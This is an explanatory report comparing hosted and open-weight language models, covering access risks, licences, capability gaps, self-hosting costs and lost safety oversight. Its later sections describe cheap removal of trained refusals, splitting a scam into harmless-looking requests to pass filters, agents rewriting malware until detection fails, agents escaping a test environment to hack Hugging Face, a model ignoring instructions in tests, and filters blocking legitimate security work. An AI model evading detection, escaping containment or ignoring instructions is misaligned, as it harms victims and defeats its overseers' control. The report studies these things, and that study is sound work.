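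In *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the software and security engineer Micah Lee (2026) objects to this arrangement. He compares the filter to a "cop agent" reading over the user's shoulder and says it often stops legitimate security work. Researchers can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for looser limits, and many US security companies get them. Lee sees some merit in restricting powerful models, but thinks it is undemocratic for two chief executives, in consultation with the Trump administration, to decide who may use them. He recommends learning to work with open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

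This is good advice for a researcher whose requests the filters keep refusing. Lee's impression from using GLM-5.3 is that it is about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at software engineering. He puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, and a researcher who can't get an answer from the best model loses little by using a slightly older one. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, since even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Lee thinks an individual could run, needs something like a Mac with 512 GB of memory.

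Some provider rules protect the provider's business as well as the public. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems, which the company says is standard in the industry. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to show when this happened but kept the restriction (Fortune, 2026). A researcher comparing Fable 5 with other models on such tasks in the first days could have unknowingly tested a weakened service.

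### What a downloaded copy secures

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model on a customer's own server, it would have kept working on the night of 12 June, because Anthropic could not have switched it off. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon reports for Reuters that the French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

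A court or government can still forbid people to use a downloaded model, but it would have to enforce the ban against each user, whereas an order to a single hosted provider can cut off millions of people within hours. An organisation that runs its copy on a rented server should keep another on its own disk.

### Licences, fixes and chips

Like Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, Meta's Llama licences limit what people may do with model files they already have. The Llama 3.1 licence ends if the user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. The Llama 4 terms withhold the licence from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there, though they may use products that others build with Llama 4. An EU company could download and run the model, but it would have no right to. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, avoid most of these problems.

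The owner also depends on other people to fix security flaws like those in Ollama and llama.cpp. If the developers of the serving software dropped support for an old model, its owner would have to keep using an outdated program, switch to a new model, or pay somebody to maintain the code.

Someone who runs a model locally can still become dependent on its maker by using the company's other programs. Lee recommends Z.ai's weights but advises against opening an account with the company. Its coding program, ZCode, had uploaded source code to Alibaba's cloud without the users' consent. Running GLM-5.3 with a different coding program avoids this risk.

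Organizations that run their own models still depend on chip suppliers. Since 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so a Chinese company may have the weights of a large model and still struggle to buy the machines to run it. Chips already installed keep working, but they wear out, and newer models may need more memory than these chips have. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that China now has its own chips and software, though not the most advanced. Most other countries have to import chips even if they run their own models.

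### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

People who run their own models will eventually want newer ones, which developers have no duty to publish. Much of the supply of leading open-weight models depends on a handful of Chinese companies and on what Beijing lets them release. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters in June that US developers had moved to closed models and "now there are only Chinese models in open source". This was an exaggeration. Siemens told Reuters that it uses NVIDIA's Nemotron alongside Chinese models, and the French company Mistral has since published the weights of Mistral Large 4.

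Those companies benefit from openness now. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the US order and announced that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day. Z.ai has a sound commercial reason to publish weights while customers are worried about US providers, but it could stop if a closed model would earn it more.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology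 would remain freely exportable.

The draft changes nothing for someone who already has Kimi K3 on a disk. Its successor may not be exempt, because an unreleased model is not already public. If the successor fell under one of the 23 technologies, Moonshot would presumably need at least a simple licence, which the government could refuse or delay. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

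In the summer of 2026, people in the US argued over whether to ban open weights. Supporters of a ban reason that nobody can recall a published file, so the government could never do to an open-weight model what it did to Fable 5. Opponents answer that a US ban would stop American developers from publishing weights but not Chinese developers, and that users abroad would download the Chinese models instead. Shah expected even the order against Anthropic, which didn't apply to open weights, to increase demand for them.

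The two sides partly disagree about what a ban would cover. If it covered only publishing, users would keep the copies they have but would have fewer American models to replace them with. If it also covered hosting and commercial use, an American law firm running a Chinese model on its own server might have to stop, although the file would still work. Neither version would erase copies that people abroad already have.

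Describing a threshold for hosted models, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. If the same rule applied to open weights, officials would have to review a model before publication, because the weights could not be recalled afterward. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the leading models, so open-weight developers were likely to reach that level soon. Under such a rule, an American developer might decide that a closed model was less trouble.

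### Cheaper protection

A company that mainly fears losing access can use models from several developers instead of running one itself. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. For ChapsVision, independence means having a credible alternative ready when a key service stops.

A contract with a second provider is usually much cheaper than a server room, and most of the work is preparing to switch. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every internal tool that calls the model, including those that reach it through another supplier's product. They should also check which model each tool falls back on, and whether their contracts and industry rules allow the replacement. A hospital should test the second model on its own old cases while the first is still available, so that doctors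 don't have to test an unfamiliar model on new patients.

A second provider offers more protection if it is not subject to the same government as the first. A customer with contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI would still have had service during June's suspension, but a wider order could have stopped both. The US government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their general release. Adding a European provider, or an open-weight model that several companies host in different countries, reduces this risk.

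| Event | Second closed provider | Open-weight model with several hosts | Own copy on own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | The customer moves to a different model | Another host may still offer the same one | Nothing changes |
| The price rises | The customer can switch if the other is cheaper | Hosts compete on price for the same model | The owner pays for hardware, power and staff instead |
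| The provider closes the account | The other account still works | Another host may accept the customer | There is no account to close |
| Filters block legitimate work | The other provider may have similar filters | Depends on the host | Only refusals trained into the model remain |
| A government bans one hosted model | The other still works unless the order covers it too | Hosts in other countries may be out of reach | The copy works, but using it may be illegal |

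Price can be a reason to include an open-weight model anyway. Gordon lists output prices of $3.48 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5. Comparing prices alone overstates DeepSeek's advantage because its model was weaker, but the gap is large enough to make V4 Pro worth trying on routine work.

Many companies don't think independence is worth much extra money. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46 per cent of UK organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent said cost and performance outweighed such concerns (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*). The 43 per cent figure is the more convincing one because CUDO sells computing capacity and would gain from more worry about foreign providers.

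An organisation can also download a model as a backup without running it. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB fits on an ordinary external drive. If its usual provider ended service, the organisation could rent a large enough server and load the model. This would take preparation, and it would fail if no cloud company had a suitable machine available at the time. A smaller model on hardware the organisation already owns would let staff continue with simple tasks in the meantime.

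## What self-hosting costs in capability, money and staff

A small model that staff keep for emergencies can do less than the hosted one they normally use. The best open-weight model is three or four months behind the best closed model, but it needs a data-centre server. A model that fits on a laptop is much further behind. Headlines about a narrowing gap are usually about very large models, so they are a poor guide for an office that wants to buy one machine.

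### The best open-weight model against the best closed one

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 11.

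For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

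That rule favors the open-weight models. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since 2023 at three months and 7 points, so the gap had since widened slightly.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 a few days later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on the Progress Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Raschka's figure is for a single day and a different index, so it doesn't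 prove that the gap has shrunk since May.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and it keeps growing for an owner who never replaces the old one. A hospital that keeps the same model version for two years so that its results stay reproducible will end up more than two years behind.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An agency that is not allowed to use Chinese models can therefore expect a lag of about six months.

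Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its main Intelligence Index so that 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Epoch mentions the same pattern and suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. But the revision also added new subjects and harder questions, so the private tests may not account for the whole increase. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the gap was still 11 or 12 points in early December.

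Epoch also points out that closed labs don't release some of their strongest models. This makes the labs' true lead larger, but it doesn't affect customers, who can't buy those models.

### The best model that fits the machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular tests.

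In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. Newer figures, which use a revised version of the index, look much worse for small models. Artificial Analysis gives a score of 20 to two models that fit on a good laptop, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B (*Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It gives 11 to MiniCPM5, which runs faster because it uses fewer than 3 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token (*MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B*, 2026).

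| Hardware | Open-weight model | Score | Points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | MiniCPM5, 15 billion parameters | 11 | 47 |
| Good laptop or one graphics card | Nanbeige4.3-33B or Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 38 |
| Data-centre server | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | 46 | 12 |

The 38 points show that a solicitor with a laptop faces a far larger gap than the 93 days between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, although nobody has converted the points into months.

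The laptop models are also slow on hard tasks because they write a lot of reasoning before they answer. Nanbeige's model used an average of 158,000 tokens per task on the index, and Qwen's used 110,000. At 20 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a model of this size on a good laptop, 158,000 tokens would take about two hours and twelve minutes.

Two models with the same overall score can suit very different users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, Nanbeige's model solved 30 per cent of the tasks and Qwen's 6 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen's model did better on office work and difficult exam questions. In a test of factual knowledge, Nanbeige's model declined to answer 71 per cent of the questions and got 12 per cent right, while Qwen's got 17 per cent right but made up answers more often. A hospital might well prefer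 the model that more often declines to answer. Anyone choosing between the two should try both on their own work.

### Small gaps and large ones

In ordinary conversation, people barely notice the difference between the best open-weight and closed models. On the website Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the leading closed model, one of Google's Gemini 4 family, at 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, at 1,488. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 56 per cent of the time. These votes measure preference, and people sometimes prefer an incorrect answer.

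Kimi K3 also did very well at coding. Mozilla reports that it entered a blind vote on website code in first place, and that it scored 88.3 on an older version of Terminal-Bench, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. Much of Mozilla's comparison rests on tests that the developers ran themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written by industry analysts, also says that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its money.

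The gap is wider in professional office work. Mozilla found Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on a test of such work, equivalent to winning about 63 per cent of comparisons. The gap is wider still for very long documents. On a test of finding several planted facts in a text of a million tokens, roughly 1,500 pages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 41 per cent. The solicitor would lose little by using an open-weight model to summarise a letter, but might lose a lot by using one to search the full evidence in a fraud case.

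Open-weight models also do worse at long jobs than at short ones. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla calculated that they trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. At any moment, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla calls its method a simplified version of METR's.

The pattern is the same in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and found it about four months behind on short, narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises in simulated networks. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

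Lee estimated a four-month lag for models in general, so security researchers who follow his advice to work with GLM-5.3 give up somewhat more capability than that figure implies.

### When a server pays for itself

A server saves money only after the hosted bills it replaces have covered its price:

months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly running cost)

Suppose a firm pays $3,000 a month for a hosted model and could do the same work on a $40,000 server that costs $600 a month to power, cool and maintain. Switching would save $2,400 a month, so the server would pay for itself in about 17 months. If looking after the server also takes $3,000 worth of staff time a month, self-hosting costs $600 a month more than the hosted model, and the firm never recovers the price of the server.

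| Monthly hosted bill | Power, cooling, maintenance | Staff time | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $600 | None | 17 |
| $3,000 | $600 | $1,000 | 29 |
| $3,000 | $600 | $3,000 | Never |
| $1,500 | $600 | None | 44 |
| $600 | $600 | None | Never |

Staff time is the easiest of these costs to leave out. Somebody has to install security fixes, test each new model before doctors or lawyers rely on it, and restart the server when it fails, even at the weekend. In most rich countries, $3,000 a month pays only part of an engineer's salary. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24 per cent named maintenance and updates as a difficulty with open models and 27 per cent named infrastructure costs, while only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

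The calculation is much simpler for the solicitor. She already owns the laptop, so she saves money from the first day, as long as the small model is good enough and she doesn't count the value of the afternoon she spent setting it up.

The formula also assumes that hosted prices stay the same. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, or by half every seven or eight months. If the firm's $3,000 monthly bill fell at that rate, its future bills would total about $34,500, so the $40,000 server would never pay for itself, even with free electricity. Few bills fall that fast in practice, because customers move to newer, more expensive models and use them for more work. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

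A fair comparison sets the cost of self-hosting against the hosted price of a model about as good as the one on the server. If a firm replaces Claude Fable 5 with a small open-weight model on its own server, most of the saving comes from using a weaker model, and the firm could get much of that saving without buying hardware by paying a host to run the same small model.

### A published cost study and today's prices

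*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest published version of this calculation. For each of nine open-weight models, the researchers worked out how many graphics cards it needs and how many tokens those cards can produce in a month of eight-hour working days. They then calculated what a commercial provider would charge for the same number of tokens, counting a third as input and two-thirds as output. To get the break-even time, they divided the price of the cards by the monthly saving after paying for electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

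| Model and hardware | Tokens a month at full use | Break-even against GPT-5 | Break-even against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, one gaming card, $2,000 | 127 million | 2.3 months | 0.3 months |
| gpt-oss-120B, two data-centre cards, $30,000 | 139 million | 31 months | 3.9 months |
| Kimi K2, sixteen data-centre cards, $240,000 | 507 million | 69 months | 8.7 months |

The choice of provider affects this comparison as much as the choice of hardware, because Claude 4 Opus cost nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 for the same mix of tokens. EXAONE scored higher than Opus on average across the study's four benchmarks, though it trailed on one. Developers often tune small models to such tests, so these scores don't show that EXAONE could have replaced Opus on difficult tasks.

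Pan and colleagues counted only the price of the graphics cards. Including the rest of the computer, installation and staff would lengthen the break-even times, and they leave staffing and maintenance to future research. But they also assumed that two data-centre cards produce only 220 tokens a second. A server that processes many users' requests in one batch can produce several times as much, so a very busy office could break even sooner.

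Their advice to small companies is wrong. They write that firms using fewer than 10 million tokens a month can recover the cost of a gaming card in 0.3 to 3 months, but they calculated those times for a card producing 95 to 127 million tokens a month. Ten million tokens from GPT-5 would have cost about $71 a month, so a $2,000 card would have taken around 29 months to pay off, though a firm that followed the advice would have lost little money.

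Providers' prices have changed since the study. Alkiek and colleagues give $50 per million output tokens for a leading closed model in September 2026, down from $75 for Claude 4 Opus. If input prices fell in proportion, the gpt-oss-120B server would now take about six months instead of four to break even against the top model.

At the cheaper end, customers of hosted models now get far more for their money. A hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. With the study's mix of tokens, that comes to $7.33 per million, almost the same as the $7.08 that GPT-5 cost in 2025. At the new price, the formula gives the gpt-oss-120B server a break-even time of 30 months instead of 31. But its owner would be saving money by running a model from August 2025 instead of renting one of the best open-weight models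 in the world.

Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on one's own machines is far more expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. If the file is at least as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 TB, holding the weights alone would take at least twenty of the study's data-centre cards, at a cost of $300,000 or more. To recover that in three years, an organisation would have to replace more than 1.1 billion hosted tokens a month, even if electricity and staff were free. That is over twice what Pan and colleagues expected Kimi K2's sixteen cards to produce.

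### Idle machines

Hosted services charge per token, whereas a server costs almost the same whether it is busy or idle. If a firm buys a server for 100 users and only 50 use it, the server replaces only half of the hosted bill it was meant to replace. In the example with the $40,000 server, that lengthens the break-even time from 17 months to 44. If use is only a fifth of what the firm expected, the saving disappears.

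A server that office staff use at full capacity for eight hours a day, five days a week, is still idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours. Actual use is lower because demand typically peaks around ten in the morning and drops at lunch, and the firm has to buy enough capacity for the peak. A provider has customers in many time zones, so its machines can serve others when the office is closed.

In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 per cent of the organisations running AI in production said the graphics processors they use sit idle at least half the time. The September survey had 102 respondents, all of whom worked for or consulted to organisations with at least 100 employees. It covered both rented and owned processors. The respondents may have been guessing, but the August survey gave a similar figure of 80 per cent.

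Only 10 per cent of the organisations had a finance-approved figure for the return on their AI hardware, so many evidently buy more without knowing whether earlier purchases paid for themselves.

A firm can raise utilisation by saving work for the night. A hospital could summarise old records after its clinics close. Several hospitals could also share one server, but this brings the problems with separating users described earlier. Renting a server by the hour and switching it off in the evening also avoids paying for idle time. Pan and colleagues note that large companies often already own graphics processors. Running a model on these when they would otherwise be idle costs little extra, and this is probably the best financial case for self-hosting.

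### Sending only the hard questions out

A common compromise is to answer easy questions on a small local model and send hard ones to a hosted model. One method is a *router*, a program that assesses each question and chooses a model before either answers. Another is a *cascade*, in which the small model answers first, then a second program scores the answer and forwards the question to the hosted model if the score is low.

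Both methods depend on recognising when a question is too hard for the small model. HARISSA, a system by Alkiek and colleagues, does this by examining the model's activations, which only someone with the weights can do. To prepare the system, the researchers had a model answer questions with known answers, then trained that model further so that its activations would show whether an answer was right.

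On a device with one model, HARISSA can work without having to send any question off-site. The model first writes a quick answer, and a simple statistical formula uses the activations at the answer's last token to estimate the probability that it is correct. If the probability is too low, the model discards the answer and tries again with step-by-step reasoning. If the second answer also looks doubtful, HARISSA can withhold it and refer the question to a person.

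The table gives accuracy and average time per question for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, when it had to answer every question.

| Multiple-choice test | Quick answers only | Always reasoning | HARISSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 78.8%, 10 seconds | 86.2%, 81 seconds | 85.7%, 33 seconds |
| Medical entrance exam questions | 63.6%, 8 seconds | 68.6%, 66 seconds | 68.5%, 38 seconds |
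| General reasoning | 82.2%, 6 seconds | 90.6%, 45 seconds | 88.7%, 12 seconds |

HARISSA was nearly as accurate as using reasoning on every question and took well under half the time on average. It used reasoning on only 29 per cent of the licensing questions.

HARISSA was less good at catching the errors that remained. When Alkiek and colleagues let it refer licensing questions to a person, it referred 8.7 per cent of them and so avoided 32 per cent of its wrong answers. That is nearly four times as many as it would have avoided by referring the same number of questions at random, but it would still have answered almost one question in ten wrongly. A doctor would have to check all its answers, including those it didn't refer.

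On a server with four sizes of the Qwen model, HARISSA answered the licensing questions much more accurately than two earlier cascades, at about the same speed. Using only the largest size, which has 27 billion parameters, raised accuracy from HARISSA's 81.8 per cent to 88.4 per cent but increased the time from 12 seconds to 30. An office that already has enough memory for the largest model may prefer its slower but more accurate answers.

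The tests were all multiple-choice, and the researchers trained the system separately for each one. A discharge summary has no list of options and no single right answer, so a hospital would first need many of its own cases with graded answers. The times come from a data-centre card, and a laptop would usually be slower.

If a cascade sends doubtful questions to a hosted model instead of a person, accuracy should improve, because the hosted model is much stronger. The firm may save a smaller share of its hosted bill than the share of questions it answers locally, because hard questions tend to need long answers. If the hardest fifth of its questions accounts for half the bill, the $40,000 server again takes 44 months to pay for itself.

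The provider receives each prompt sent to the hosted model and any documents needed to answer it, including their private contents, subject to the retention rules of an ordinary hosted account. The solicitor's routine letters would stay on her laptop, but the dispute her client most wants to keep quiet would go to the provider because it is too complicated for the small model.

Even if only one question in ten is escalated to the provider, a client whose case involves 20 questions has an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them is sent there, assuming the hard questions occur at random.

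Routing can protect privacy if it checks how sensitive the material is before how hard the question is. The solicitor could keep client files in a program that has no access to the hosted model, and use the hosted model only for general points of law, typing those questions herself and leaving out names and facts from the case. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for companies, in which sensitive work stays on the local server and overflow from busy periods goes to a hosted service. This also lets the company buy a smaller server and use more of its capacity. Hard questions about client files must then go to the small model or to a person, so the firm accepts slower or weaker answers on the files it most wants to protect.

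## What safety oversight loses when no provider sees the use

A solicitor who runs a language model on her own laptop can use it on client files without any provider reading them. A fraudster who downloads the same model gets the same privacy, so the company that made it can't see what he asks it, refuse to serve him or report him to the police.

### Oversight on a hosted model

Suppose he used a hosted chat service instead to court lonely people online and then ask them for money. The model itself might refuse, because developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests. A filter, which is a separate program that scores each prompt and answer, could also block either one.

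He could get past both by asking only for harmless pieces, such as a dating profile for an engineer on an oil rig, a translation of an affectionate message, or a letter about a hospital bill. The provider has a better chance of catching him if it compares conversations across sessions and accounts. Each conversation looks innocent on its own, but together they look like a scam if forty accounts, all paid for with one card, describe different engineers with the same hospital bill.

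When a provider can see how its model is used, an employee can read the chats, close accounts and pass evidence to the authorities. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to work out who is behind an account, and the company uses what they learn to strengthen its safeguards.

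Finally, the provider can correct or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

| Layer | On a hosted service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines plainly harmful requests | They remain in the original file, but users can remove them |
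| Filters on each request | A separate program blocks prompts or answers | None, unless whoever runs the model installs a filter and leaves it on |
| Comparison across sessions and accounts | The provider links requests that look harmless one by one | An organisation can compare its own users; the developer sees nobody |
| Human review | The provider's staff read suspicious chats | An organisation's own staff can do it |
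| Bans | The provider closes the account | An organisation can lock an employee out of its server, but nobody can ban a person who has the file |
| Reports to authorities | The provider passes on evidence | Only if the organisation reports its own people |
| Correction or withdrawal | The provider changes the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |

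Trained refusals are the only one of these layers contained in the model file, and they are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to make refusals more durable, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo these efforts too, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments.

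Many people who want a model without refusals can get one that somebody else has already altered. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for attacks, but left up others by the same person. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says a model altered this way is just "an answering machine". He has a point, since a security researcher whose legitimate questions keep being refused might want exactly that.

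An organisation can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. If a hospital trains a model further on its old discharge summaries, the model may become more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the summaries contain nothing harmful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this effect with ordinary, widely used training data. Further training therefore calls for new safety tests, as a software update does.

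Publishing weights can also make hosted models less safe. Attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones in private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Looking for the same weaknesses through a closed service is harder because the provider may notice.

### What providers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, as well as the designs of a drone's vision system. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products stopped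 detecting it.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

In each case Anthropic cut off the activity, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. Monitoring clearly catches real criminals, but Anthropic often acted after the theft, too late to protect the first victims. One attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim.

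*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes OpenAI's cases from early 2026, which include romance scams and covert political influence campaigns. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that some of the people behind these operations use several AI models at different stages. A provider that bans one of these people may stop only part of the operation, and that person can do the rest with a model on their own machine.

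### Harm involving open-weight models

The clearest evidence comes from image models, which people can download and run just as they can language models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, warned that offenders were making such images offline with freely available software. It found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal. In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before.

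The companies that made image models could not undo this. Stability AI, which released the popular Stable Diffusion model in 2022, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 later that year, but people who wanted such images kept using the older versions.

Hosting alone doesn't prevent this kind of abuse. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's hosted Grok made sexualised images of real women, and some of children, on a huge scale. xAI was slow to act, but in January it restricted the feature for everyone, which it could do because it hosted the model.

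People use language models to write sexual scenarios involving children, as shown by the role-play chatbots that UpGuard found on exposed servers. The evidence on cybercrime is less direct. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports findings from the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated hackers have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. TeamT5 says DeepSeek's models are popular with these groups because they perform well and the hackers can customise them. However, the firm couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and the groups may have had other reasons to step up their attacks.

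### What the numbers leave out

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 832 accounts | Accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and could analyse in detail | Its other bans, and everyone it missed |
| 6,500 models | Copies on Hugging Face with labels for removed safeguards, July 2026 | How many people run them, and for what |
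| 3,440 videos | AI-generated abuse videos that the IWF found in 2025 | Videos that nobody shared where the IWF could find them |
| Attacks more than doubled | TeamT5's estimate for Chinese state-affiliated groups | Which models they used, and how much of the rise AI caused |

Anthropic says the 832 accounts are only some of those it banned. No comparable figure can exist for downloaded models, because nobody can ban their users. Investigators learn about private use only when they seize a computer, find traces of a model in malicious software, or see the user boast about it.

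Compared with locally run models, closed models look worse in the public record than they are. Most of the detailed accounts of misuse involve Claude and ChatGPT because Anthropic and OpenAI can read the chats. If a thief used only a model on his own server, the crime would appear in the statistics as an ordinary theft, with no mention of AI.

For the same reason, a lack of proven cases is weak evidence that open-weight models do little harm. It is still some evidence, since a large rise in attacks would show up in victims' losses whoever ran the model, but connecting those losses to a particular model could take a long time.

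### When the model's own agents misbehave

Downloading a model removes much less oversight when the concern is the model's own behaviour rather than the user's intentions. An agent may delete files it was told to leave alone, or use a password it happens to find. The organisation running the agent has good reason to watch for such actions itself.

An organisation that runs a model on its own server can also record more than a hosted customer can, including the model's full written reasoning, every file it opens and every command it runs. It can stop the model in the middle of a task. Such monitoring is worth doing with current open-weight models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

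However, a single organisation has too few cases to spot rare faults. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an office that gives it 2,000 tasks a year has an 18 per cent chance of seeing this happen at all in a given year. A provider that handles a million tasks a day would see about 100 cases daily, if its monitoring worked, and could warn everyone. Offices that run their own agents could get some of this benefit by reporting incidents to the developer, who would not otherwise learn of them.

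Agents inside a closed lab can also do serious damage. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* attributes the breach to OpenAI, which has disclosed that agents escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. The filters and account bans that OpenAI applies to customers do not protect against agents that OpenAI itself is testing.

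Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

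### Should developers publish the most capable weights?

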